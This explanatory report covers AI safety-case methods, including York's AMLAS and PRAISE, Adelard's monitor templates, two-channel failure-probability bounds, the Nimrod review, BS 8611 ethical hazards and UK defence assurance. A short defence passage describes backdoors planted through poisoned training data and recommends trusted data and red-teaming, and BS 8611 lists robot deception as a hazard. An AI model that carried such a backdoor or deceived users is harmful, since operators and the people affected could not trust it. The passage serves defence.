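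York's methods address this by requiring a second layer of argument about confidence. Black squares in the patterns, called assurance claim points, mark where the developer must give reasons to trust the data, the training or the list of hazards. This puts the "+1" principle into practice. For each piece of evidence, Hawkins and colleagues ask whether it is appropriate, given the limits of that type of evidence, and whether it is trustworthy. Trustworthiness depends on the people, methods and tools that produced the evidence, how independent they were, and how thoroughly others reviewed it. AMLAS also requires a written justification that any formal property captures the original requirement. A reviewer who checked that justification should notice the exchanged numbers.

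This makes weak evidence easier to find, but a developer can fill in the second layer as carelessly as the first. AMLAS also leaves some of the hardest parts of the argument undeveloped. It requires claims that the test environment sufficiently represents real use and that any formal model sufficiently represents the trained one, but provides no further argument for either. SACE now calls for both justifications in the verification plan but does not specify how close the match must be. An assessor still has to examine the results behind the diagram, such as how many of the simulated vehicle's missions exceeded 20 steps.

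## Argument templates, failure probabilities and doubts about safety cases

York's patterns give developers the structure of an argument, but reviewers still have to find out whether the evidence is any good. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who worked for the consultancy Adelard, wrote five templates for Dstl that also list reasons why each argument might fail. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. Developers have to adapt them rather than just fill in the blanks.

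The templates use CAE with a small set of permitted steps, called blocks. A developer may, for example, split a claim into parts, replace a vague claim with a precise one, or calculate a value. Each step needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. In the drum store, a developer could split the claim that the robot will not strike a drum into claims about detection and braking. The side claim is that the robot cannot strike a drum in any other way. This would be false if the floor sloped and the brakes released whenever the power failed.

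### An AI sensor and its monitor, claim by claim

The monitor template concerns a sensor that uses AI, guards that check it, and recovery functions that act when a guard raises an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues had a self-driving vehicle in mind. Suppose instead that the drum robot has a neural network that recognises drums in camera pictures and estimates how far away they are. The claims would then be roughly these:

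- The sensor and its monitor keep the robot from driving into a drum.
  - The network recognises and locates drums well enough.
  - The guards detect when the robot may be leaving its safe limits.
    - Environment guard: the store still resembles the training pictures.
    - Health guard: the network's answers are stable.
    - Behaviour guard: the reported distances are physically possible.
  - The recovery functions bring the robot back within its limits in time.
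  - Side claim: the sensor, guards and recovery functions are together sufficient.

The claim about the network will probably be modest. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it plausible in 2021 to claim that a system could track 80 per cent of pedestrians visible for at least a second. A safety case could hardly rest on that alone, so it has to rely heavily on the guards.

An environment guard can be as simple as a photocell that detects that the lights have gone out. Subtler changes are harder to detect. One method trains the network to give a confidence value *c* with each prediction *P*. During training, the developer scores the network on a mixture of its prediction and the true answer *T*:

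*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*.

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 with a confidence of 0.2, the mixture is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86. Low confidence improves a bad score but carries a penalty, so training favours it only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. The confidence value is not a probability, so the developer has to find a suitable alarm threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the network changes.

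A health guard can make small random changes to the most influential parts of a picture and count how often the network's label stays the same. If 92 of 100 altered pictures are still labelled "drum", the confidence is 0.92. The environment guard is still needed, because the network may give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label in all 100 versions.

If a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second appears to be 3 metres from a drum in one picture and 8 metres from it half a second later, a behaviour guard could detect the error. It would miss an error that is physically plausible, such as 3.2 metres instead of 3.

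Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the guards because the guards need more assurance than the sensor, and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. The learned confidence value does not fit this rule well because it comes from the network itself, and they accept that it would probably not be independent enough to be the only guard. Adelard has since become more cautious. In its 2026 research for ONR, it advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect inputs that differ from the training data.

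Recovery may mean correcting the robot's course, slowing down, halting or returning to the start. Conventional software can do all of these, so ordinary engineering evidence is enough. The developer still has to choose when recovery begins, because guards that are too sensitive will keep stopping the robot and guards that are not sensitive enough will stop it too late.

The side claim requires the hardest reasoning. The developer has to show that the sensor and the guards will not fail together, as they might if both were behind the same dusty window. If no single sensor and guard are good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing all the sensors with a continuously updated model of the surroundings. If one sensor's readings don't match the model, that sensor is probably wrong, but if most don't match, something in the store has probably moved.

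### Multiplying two small probabilities

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a guard that checks a vehicle's satellite position could plausibly remove 80 per cent of its false traffic-light detections, a fivefold improvement. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a very simple monitor can support a much stronger claim.

Littlewood had worked on the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The station's computerised protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. The target was for the system to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The hard-wired backup, which can also shut down the reactor, is so simple that it might contain no design faults.

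Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex systems, or channels, gives the wrong probability that both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in ten is hard, and that each channel fails on one in 100 of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives a joint failure rate of one in a million demands, but the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

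Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A channel is "perfect" in their sense if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is used.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. On any demand A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which gives four combinations. The system can fail in only one of them, because it is safe whenever A works or B is perfect. Therefore

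P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail at the same moment as A. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it always would, so the first factor becomes 1:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Imperfection is a permanent property of B's design. Learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

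P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* that a common fault defeats both channels:

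P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which doubles the result in the example to two in 100,000. If *p*A and *p*B both improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, improving the channels further hardly lowers the total, so the assessors have to look for common faults instead.

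Littlewood and Rushby thought proofs and failure-free tests could credibly support a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such a figure. A single failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, and the developers would have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

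### What spoils the calculation

A reactor's protection system acts only on demand, whereas a robot's AI works all the time and the monitor intervenes when necessary. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby use rates:

accidents per year ≤ *M* + *F* × *p*B.

Here *F* is how often the AI does something dangerous, *p*B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of accidents caused by anything the AI and the monitor share. Suppose the drum robot's AI steers at a drum twice a year, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and the laser scanner they share misses a drum once in 1,000 years. The bound is then 0.001 + 2 × 0.001 = 0.003 collisions a year, or about one every 330 years.

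This average combines a 99.9 per cent chance that the monitor's design is perfect with a 0.1 per cent chance that it has a fault which might let through both collisions every year. It does not mean that the monitor misses one dangerous approach in every 1,000. If a site bought 50 identical robots and one had the fault, they all would.

The calculation also covers only the hazards that the monitor checks for. Suppose one in ten of the AI's dangerous actions involves a cable on the floor, below the scanner's beam. These actions cause 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 accidents a year, or one every five years, and no proof about the monitor's program will reduce that number.

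Littlewood and Rushby describe a case of a poorly chosen check. On 8 February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They advise basing a monitor's checks on the claims in the safety case, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements.

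False alarms can be dangerous too. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and it reset part of the electronics when the aircraft really did roll that fast. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so a higher probability of perfection would have made no difference.

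A developer can compare the two kinds of error by multiplying the rate of each by its cost. If a collision with a drum costs £1 million, the 0.003 collisions a year cost £3,000 a year on average. If dust on the scanner stops the robot needlessly once a month, at £500 a time, the false alarms cost £6,000 a year. The monitor is still well worth having, because two collisions a year without it would cost £2 million. But the developer should now put more effort into reducing the false alarms caused by dust than into the proof.

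### Can anyone quantify how often an AI fails?

In 2024 CNSC, ONR and NRC said there was still no way to quantify an AI component's chance of failure. The two-channel result shows that a safety case can be made without that number. If assessors set *p*A to 1, as the British regulators advised after their 2023 pilot, the bound becomes roughly *C* + *p*B. With a one in 10,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound for the whole system is about one in 9,000, with no assumption about the AI. This supports the three regulators' conclusion that integrity may have to come from the architecture.

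Taken literally, though, their statement is too strong, because a network that has stopped learning can be tested like any other component. Littlewood and Rushby consider that tests can support failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and someone can reliably judge whether each response is correct. Under those conditions, 299 demands without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on fewer than one in 100.

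Even such a modest figure is valuable because it can be combined with a claim about the monitor. Littlewood and a colleague, Andrey Povyakalo, found a rule for doing this, in which the claims are multiplied and the doubts are added. If assessors are 90 per cent confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below one in 100, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent, so they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. The rule does not require the assessors' beliefs about the two channels to be independent.

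AI makes both conditions harder to meet, because retraining can invalidate old test results and many tasks lack a full specification of the correct answer. Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. The regulators' statement is therefore reasonable for the very low failure probabilities that nuclear safety often needs and for surroundings that can change, but it is wrong for a fixed network with a narrow task and a modest target. ONR's own second trial discussed such a target for detecting weld defects.

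### The Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

All these figures depend on people looking honestly for faults. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod not long before the fire, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger.

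Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so the safety case became a paper exercise to document that belief. BAE Systems presented its part of the work as complete although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the organisations that use them do more of the work.

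One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether an inspector with a detailed rule book would have noticed the duct. Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. This confirmation bias can affect honest and competent engineers as well as careless ones. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

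Her criticism applies less to hazard analysis, which is already a search for ways a system can cause harm, than to the argument engineers write afterwards, when a company has spent years on a product and wants to sell it. The usual safeguard is an independent reviewer, but the Nimrod's safety case had one and was still flawed.

### Writing the doubts into the case

The Dstl templates draw on Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in a 2020 manifesto. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished only when its authors and reviewers can think of no credible new information that would change the conclusion. This requires searching for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and recording them in the safety case with the answers.

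Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the drum robot touched a drum. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the fact that all the braking trials took place on a clean floor. The developer could answer this doubt with trials on a dusty floor, or limit the claim to floors that staff have swept that day. Other doubts may require a simpler design or a different argument. Reviewers can see which doubts remain unanswered, and the dutyholder has to decide whether to accept them.

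Assurance 2.0 also changes how engineers judge evidence. They consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, as well as if it were true. Suppose a good drum detector passes an easy test 99 per cent of the time and a poor one passes it 90 per cent of the time. An assessor who starts with even odds that the detector is good should be only 52 per cent sure of it after a pass. If a good detector passes a harder test 95 per cent of the time and a poor one only 5 per cent, a pass should make the same assessor, again starting from even odds, 95 per cent sure. Comparing the two likelihoods counters confirmation bias, because passing a test that almost any detector would pass adds very little support for the claim, however well the result fits it.

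The method is less definite about how much the doubts together should reduce confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call the necessary "calculus of confidence" a research topic. In many cases, assessors address each doubt until they no longer consider it significant, then describe their confidence as "adequate". Authors could also list only the doubts they know how to answer, so the method still needs sceptical reviewers from outside the project.

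There is little evidence that stating doubts explicitly makes systems safer. For the Dstl templates, Adelard held two workshops with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany. The published examples include 13 doubts about the monitor, such as whether guards react too slowly or share the sensor's weaknesses. Four more were outside the template's scope, including how a person takes over when the monitor fails. The workshops show that experts can find many doubts when asked, but not that they found the important ones or more than an ordinary review would have. A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed safety case and ask only one of them to use the method.

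Research on assurance cases rarely provides that kind of comparison. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, observed that most studies of machine-learning systems do not test their methods on case studies showing that a network satisfies the claims. The studies often omit the complete safety case too, so others cannot check or build on it. Researchers also use "doubts", "defeaters" and "uncertainties" inconsistently, so it is hard to tell whether a method covers every type of weakness.

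Sivakumar and colleagues want software to generate more of each safety case. They mention a preliminary case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that was already 200 pages long. Automation could keep such documents up to date, but it could also make it easier to produce them as a paper exercise. Given the Nimrod accident, tools that find gaps in an argument would be more useful.

### AI-modulated systems

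Many doubts about a monitor concern people, data and suppliers, which a diagram of the robot leaves out. Adelard's 2026 research for ONR therefore considers the whole "AI-modulated system". This includes the AI and its monitors, the training data, the people who design, operate and approve the system, and any outside company that supplies or hosts the model. Adelard avoids the more common "AI-enabled" because it implies that the AI is an improvement before anyone has shown this.

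A dutyholder can justify such a system with one or more of three claims: that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other equipment or people prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. For the drum robot, a collision at very low speed might be tolerable, the monitor would prevent faster ones, and workers would receive less radiation because they would no longer patrol the store.

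The monitor has to keep the AI within conditions that are both safe and useful. Such conditions are hardest to define for fully autonomous systems. Until assurance improves considerably, Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to remain restricted to uses with no safety significance or with firm external limits, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

When Adelard relies on human supervisors, it separates four tasks that designers often combine: noticing a possible problem, confirming the error, stopping further harm and correcting the cause. A supervisor may be able to do one but not another. For example, someone who sees the drum robot hesitate can press a stop button without knowing whether the camera or the network is at fault.

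### The route map

Adelard's route map for ONR is a programme of research and gradual deployment. It updates the route map in an earlier research report for ONR, which found the Safety Assessment Principles sound but suggested that the guidance on them would need interpretation for AI. The new version sorts systems into four categories, and Adelard wants the industry to begin with the simpler and less critical ones.

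| Category | Example | What research has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | AI predicts when parts will need maintenance | How to show that the AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety risk, easy to limit | AI controls an output within hard limits | How much risk monitors and guards remove |
| Some safety risk, hard to limit | A rule-based program checks the decisions of an autonomous neural network | Whether one AI can reliably monitor another |
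| Safety-critical, with strict constraints | AI whose benefits justify a significant remaining risk | Which constraints make the AI safe enough but still useful |

The boundaries between these categories are uncertain. Adelard puts maintenance predictions in the lowest category, but the three regulators' turbine example showed how advice to reduce maintenance could lead to more reactor trips. It may therefore be harder than the category suggests to argue that the AI in maintenance software cannot affect safety functions.

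The research has three overlapping phases. In the first, lasting one to two years, researchers identify the gaps. In the second, from years one to five, regulators could accept the first AI components for uses that need only low integrity. The third covers years three to ten and could extend to AI in control rooms and general-purpose AI tools. Adelard recommends trying out assurance methods on systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It also wants a survey of which uses interest the nuclear industry, because the timetable will depend on demand for AI as well as the speed of research.

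## Ethical hazards and the ethics assurance argument

Adelard's templates and route map are mostly meant to prevent physical harm, such as a robot driving into a drum. A robot can also harm people without touching them, for example by deceiving them, reporting on them to their manager, or working less well for some than for others. The 2021 RAIN white paper treats these as hazards too, and recommends that developers find them early and design them out. Researchers at the University of York have gone further and written a pattern for a whole assurance case about ethics.

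### The British Standard

The white paper took the idea from BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a guide from Britain's national standards body that engineers usually call BS 8611. The guide applies the usual vocabulary of risk assessment to a different kind of harm:

- Ethical harm is anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being.
- An ethical hazard is a potential source of ethical harm.
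- An ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm, given the frequency and severity of people's exposure to the hazard.

A companion robot that seems fond of its owner carries the hazard of deception, and the harm might be the owner's distress on learning that the fondness isn't real. Most physical hazards are also ethical hazards, because they cause fear and stress, but BS 8611 leaves physical safety to other standards.

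| Group | Hazards in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust, deception, treating the robot as human, loss of privacy, disrespect for cultural differences, addiction to robots, effects on employment |
| Application | Misuse, unsuitable use, dehumanising users and operators, a robot's misplaced trust in a human, a learning system that exceeds its remit |
| Commercial and financial | Confusion over legal responsibility and authority, effects on employment, unequal access, learning by autonomous robots, lack of informed consent or informed command |
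| Environmental | Lack of environmental awareness in the robot's design, operation or use |

The list is only a starting point. It omits the white paper's own example of an ethical hazard, hidden bias in training data, although its entry on unequal access comes close. Under BS 8611, developers should therefore first agree on the relevant ethical principles with users, other affected people and the public. They should then identify who might be affected, including animals, look for hazards and estimate each risk in numbers or words.

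To reduce a risk, the developer should first try to change the design, then add safeguards, and also inform users. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade publication's account of the guide, the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and generally no higher than if a human operator performed the same action. The developer then checks the result by one or more of six methods, including user trials, software checks, expert advice and legal review. The white paper adds that the developer should repeat the analysis whenever the mission, the users or the system changes.

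BS 8611 is guidance, so nobody can claim to comply with it. The 2016 edition acknowledged that a precise ethical specification may be hard to obtain and that different users may judge the same robot differently.

BSI withdrew that edition on 27 March 2023. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), has the same purpose but updates Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 gave ethical guidelines and Clause 7 covered verification and validation. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the page that announced the revision, explains that new types of robot had brought new hazards and warns that the suggested mitigations may not be enough in every situation.

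### A health monitor that records its operators

The white paper recommends that robots monitor their own condition, for instance by measuring vibration, so that staff can replace a part before it breaks. The paper's rule against surveillance also applies to this monitoring. Suppose two operators take turns driving an inspection robot remotely. The robot records its vibration, the motor current and every joystick command, with timestamps, to predict when the gearbox will wear out.

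Engineers often look for hazards using HAZOP, a technique in which they apply guide words such as "more", "reverse" and "as well as" to each function of a design. The website Stories and Computing describes EHAZOP, a version for ethical hazards. Applying "as well as" here reveals that the monitor records the operators as well as the gearbox. A manager could use the records to find out who drives slowly or brakes hard.

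Recording how operators drive could cause them stress and loss of trust. It could also make the robot less safe, because an operator who knows that every hard stop is recorded may hesitate before making one. The monitor is also more intrusive than a human mechanic, who learns very little about how each operator drives from inspecting the gearbox.

Deleting the operators' names doesn't solve the problem, because the manager can compare the times with the staff rota. Weekly totals may not solve it either. Suppose that the operators make *a* and *b* hard stops an hour. In the first week each drives for 10 hours and the robot records 40 hard stops. In the second, one drives for 15 hours and the other for 5, and it records 50:

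10*a* + 10*b* = 40

15*a* + 5*b* = 50.

If their habits stay the same, *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, so the manager knows which of them brakes harder.

A better design analyses the data inside the robot, reports only whether the gearbox is good, worn or due for replacement, and erases the rest. But investigators would want the joystick record after an accident, so the robot could keep the last ten minutes in encrypted form, which the safety manager and the operators' representative can unlock only together. The operators should also know about the recording and consent to it, but consent alone would be weak protection because employees may not feel free to refuse.

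To check the design, engineers can first verify that the software sends out only the state of the gearbox. They can then give an analyst the reports from 30 shifts, without the rota, and ask who was driving in each. An analyst who was guessing would get about 15 right, and 20 or more only about 5 per cent of the time. A score that high would therefore suggest that the reports still contain traces of each operator's driving style, which a manager with the rota could link to a name.

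Finally, someone should ask the operators whether they feel watched. BS 8611 calls for assessing perceived harm, because the perception itself can cause fear and stress. If the operators don't believe that the robot erases the data, the developer still needs to address their concern.

### York's ethics argument

The hazard above has a fairly clear remedy, but a system that benefits some people while putting others at risk is harder to judge, and standards offer little help with such trade-offs. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes an argument pattern called PRAISE for judging such systems.

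The ethics assurance argument's top claim is that using a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. This means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Some people may still object, so the argument has to show that their objections would be unreasonable.

The pattern uses four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system should benefit the people it affects.
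- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it should respect their capacity to live by their own reasons.
- Justice: the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy should be fairly distributed.

Transparency supports all four, because nobody can assess the argument without enough true, relevant and understandable information. York calls these the "4+1 ethical principles", which are separate from its 4+1 principles for software safety.

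Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station. The developer first lists every group that might benefit. For each benefit, the developer states its type, likelihood and importance to that group, and plans to monitor it for as long as the service runs. The developer then does the same for the risks, including psychological, economic and environmental ones.

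The third analysis concerns human autonomy. The developer asks whether the taxi manipulates or deceives people, whether they can give informed consent, and whether they can stop or avoid it if it malfunctions. The taxi should also act on reasons the people it affects would endorse. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party.

Each analysis produces a matrix. The table below combines the three matrices for some of the groups, with a few entries added to complete the example.

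| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Collision, anxiety, loss of privacy | May have to share with strangers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air, perhaps safer streets | Collision, filming by the taxi's cameras | Cannot easily opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Little say in the change |
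| Manufacturer and operator | Income | Legal claims, financial loss, damage to reputation | Few |

### Judging whether the distribution is fair

The justice argument uses the matrices in three steps. The first removes unacceptable combinations of roles. No group should bear only risks, or bear risks for a minimal benefit without compensation, and nobody's autonomy should be unduly limited. The taxi drivers' position fails this step because they gain nothing, so the service would have to offer them something, such as retraining or other work. If the developer can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues assume that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

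In the second step, the developer checks that the service won't entrench existing inequalities. For instance, passengers with disabilities may be unable to use the taxis, or poorer residents may have to travel further to find affordable transport.

The third step is a discussion between specialists and the affected groups or their representatives. They compare their intuitions about the matrices with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of process "reflective equilibrium". The residents might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse. An independent person, such as an ethicist, should keep the most powerful parties from dominating.

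The first step depends heavily on how the developer divides people into groups. Pedestrians as a whole may gain from cleaner air, but those on a street that the taxis use as a shortcut may get only more traffic. Broad groups hide such losses, but if the groups are very narrow, almost any new service will leave at least one of them with only risk. Porter and colleagues also ask how far the analysis should extend, for example to the miners who supply the raw materials or to future generations, but leave the question open.

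The third step also tests something slightly different from the top claim. Taxi drivers might accept poor retraining because they expect nothing better, even though they could reasonably have rejected it, and a stubborn company might refuse a fair plan. Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that a plan is acceptable.

Porter and colleagues said the pattern needed worked examples from real systems. Kaas, Porter and colleagues have since used it in *Ethics in conversation* to build an ethics case for AI voice agents in health care. A good test of the method would be whether it leads to design changes that other methods would have missed.

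### One case for ethics, safety and machine learning

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines the ethics argument with York's methods for whole systems (SACE) and learned components (AMLAS). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is balanced because it considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, integrated because it links the social, ethical and technical claims, and grounded because it keeps to established safety practice, such as matching the effort to the risk. According to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), the argument takes a whole-system approach. It also covers general-purpose AI models, whose new abilities may bring new hazards.

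The robo-taxi shows why the link might be useful. Suppose that its detector misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians on foot and 2 per cent of those in wheelchairs, and that one pedestrian in 100 uses a wheelchair. The average is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.515 per cent.

If the requirement is an average below 1 per cent, the detector passes. A careful developer should still discover the difference, since AMLAS calls for balanced data, but would need a basis for deciding whether a fourfold difference is acceptable. The ethics argument provides one by giving wheelchair users their own row in the risk matrix. If the taxis have no ramps, that row may show a higher risk and no benefit.

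The remedy may involve any part of the combined case. The developer could train the detector on more pictures of wheelchair users, make the taxi drive more slowly near crossings, or fit ramps. Each change then needs new evidence. A lower speed, for example, shortens the stopping distance in the safety argument and lengthens the journey time in the list of benefits.

### Does ethics make a safety case less rigorous?

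The Safety-Critical Systems Club considers ethics only where it affects safety. This limit is sensible because engineers can measure a stopping distance, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure non-physical harm or limits on autonomy. If one assurance case has to support claims about both physical safety and these other harms, its top claim can be no stronger than the weaker of the two. Porter and colleagues also respond to Munn, one of several critics who object to ethical principles in general, who calls such principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless.

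They respond to Munn that the pattern defines its terms, connects them to engineering work such as checking training data, and provides a place to argue about trade-offs. Because avoiding harm is an ethical aim, they see safety as already part of ethics and reject the idea that ethics is an addition to it.

This reply is convincing about the phrase "acceptably safe". Suppose two robot designs each cause an average of one death in 1,000 years. The first spreads the risk equally among 100 workers, while the second puts it all on one maintenance worker, who is then 100 times more likely to be killed than any worker under the first. No test of the robots can show whether the two designs are equally acceptable. British law also requires this kind of judgement in deciding whether the cost of a safety measure to the employer is grossly disproportionate to the risk to workers.

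But choosing a limit is different from measuring whether a system meets it. People who disagree about how close a robot may come to a worker can still agree on how close it came. If they disagree about whether retraining is fair compensation for a taxi driver, there may be no measurement that would settle it. The objection is therefore right about only some ethical claims. Some are easier to measure than some safety claims. Engineers can count how often a detector misses wheelchair users, but the three nuclear regulators say that nobody can yet quantify how often an AI component will fail.

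A more practical danger is that a developer will use benefits to excuse poor safety, for example by arguing that cheaper fares outweigh a risk of collision. PRAISE offers some protection, because the developer has to manage each hazard as far as possible before comparing the matrices, which should contain only tolerable risks. However, it also lets a developer justify a risk of harm with overriding benefits, so the same benefit could count twice, in the arguments about harm and fairness. A dutyholder can reduce this danger by giving the safety argument its own conclusion, which a safety regulator can reject however large the benefits are elsewhere in the case.

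## Assurance of autonomous systems in British defence

In defence, military advantage is the benefit most likely to excuse a safety risk, so the Ministry of Defence has rules about who may accept such a risk. The Ministry wants autonomous systems partly to keep people out of danger. For example, an uncrewed boat can hunt for sea mines, and a robot can approach a bomb. It also wants them for speed. The Ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the Defence Secretary and senior leaders, urged staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government's investment plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

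### Who accepts the risk

Defence Standard 00-56, now numbered 00-056, sets safety requirements for companies that supply the Ministry of Defence. Until 2005 it prescribed specific processes. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton) describes the third issue, which instead asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. The current issue, the Ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), changed every "should" in its requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. But the standard applies through each supplier's contract, which can leave out requirements that don't fit the work.

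The standard sorts risks into three bands. For a broadly acceptable risk, following current standards and good practice is usually enough. A tolerable risk is subject to the usual ALARP test of gross disproportion. An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, the safety case should also show that any trials under way are safe.

A contractor can provide the evidence, but only an "accountable person" can judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the Ministry, one such person is responsible for buying the equipment and another for operating it. The second may need a separate safety case if the operating conditions differ. For example, if a company has tested an uncrewed boat in a quiet harbour and the Navy wants to use it in a busy strait, the operating safety case has to address the risk from ferry traffic.

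A military "duty holder" is a named person, whereas the dutyholder in civil safety law is usually an organisation. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, trace this arrangement to the 2009 report on the Nimrod fire. The more serious the risk to life, the more senior the duty holder who must accept it. A commanding officer may break a safety rule in an emergency but remains accountable for the decision.

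### Dstl's advice on evidence

Dstl's 2021 booklet on assurance is an introduction with no legal force. It divides evidence into two kinds. Process-based evidence concerns how people developed the system, such as records of their methods or the supplier's past work. Product-based evidence comes from testing the finished system and from its record in service. Dstl expects a safety case to contain both. It also wants engineers to try to make the system misbehave, and suspects that a team that finds no negative evidence has not looked hard enough.

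Military systems must also cope with enemies. An attacker can create a backdoor by altering a small part of the training data, so that a network misbehaves only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. An enemy can also exploit cautious behaviour. If a boat always gives way, for instance, a few dinghies might keep it in port. Dstl recommends using training data only from trustworthy sources and having teams attack the system before an enemy does.

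A system needs more assurance when it is more likely to fail, when its failures would do more harm, when there are more copies of it, or when they run for longer. However, Dstl could not say how much assurance is enough for a given risk. The templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl in the same year help developers structure an argument, but they don't specify this either.

### What JSP 936 requires

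The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is an internal directive that all the Ministry's staff must follow. It covers AI in personnel software as well as in vehicles. The Ministry has no list of acceptable systems because it thinks acceptability depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is.

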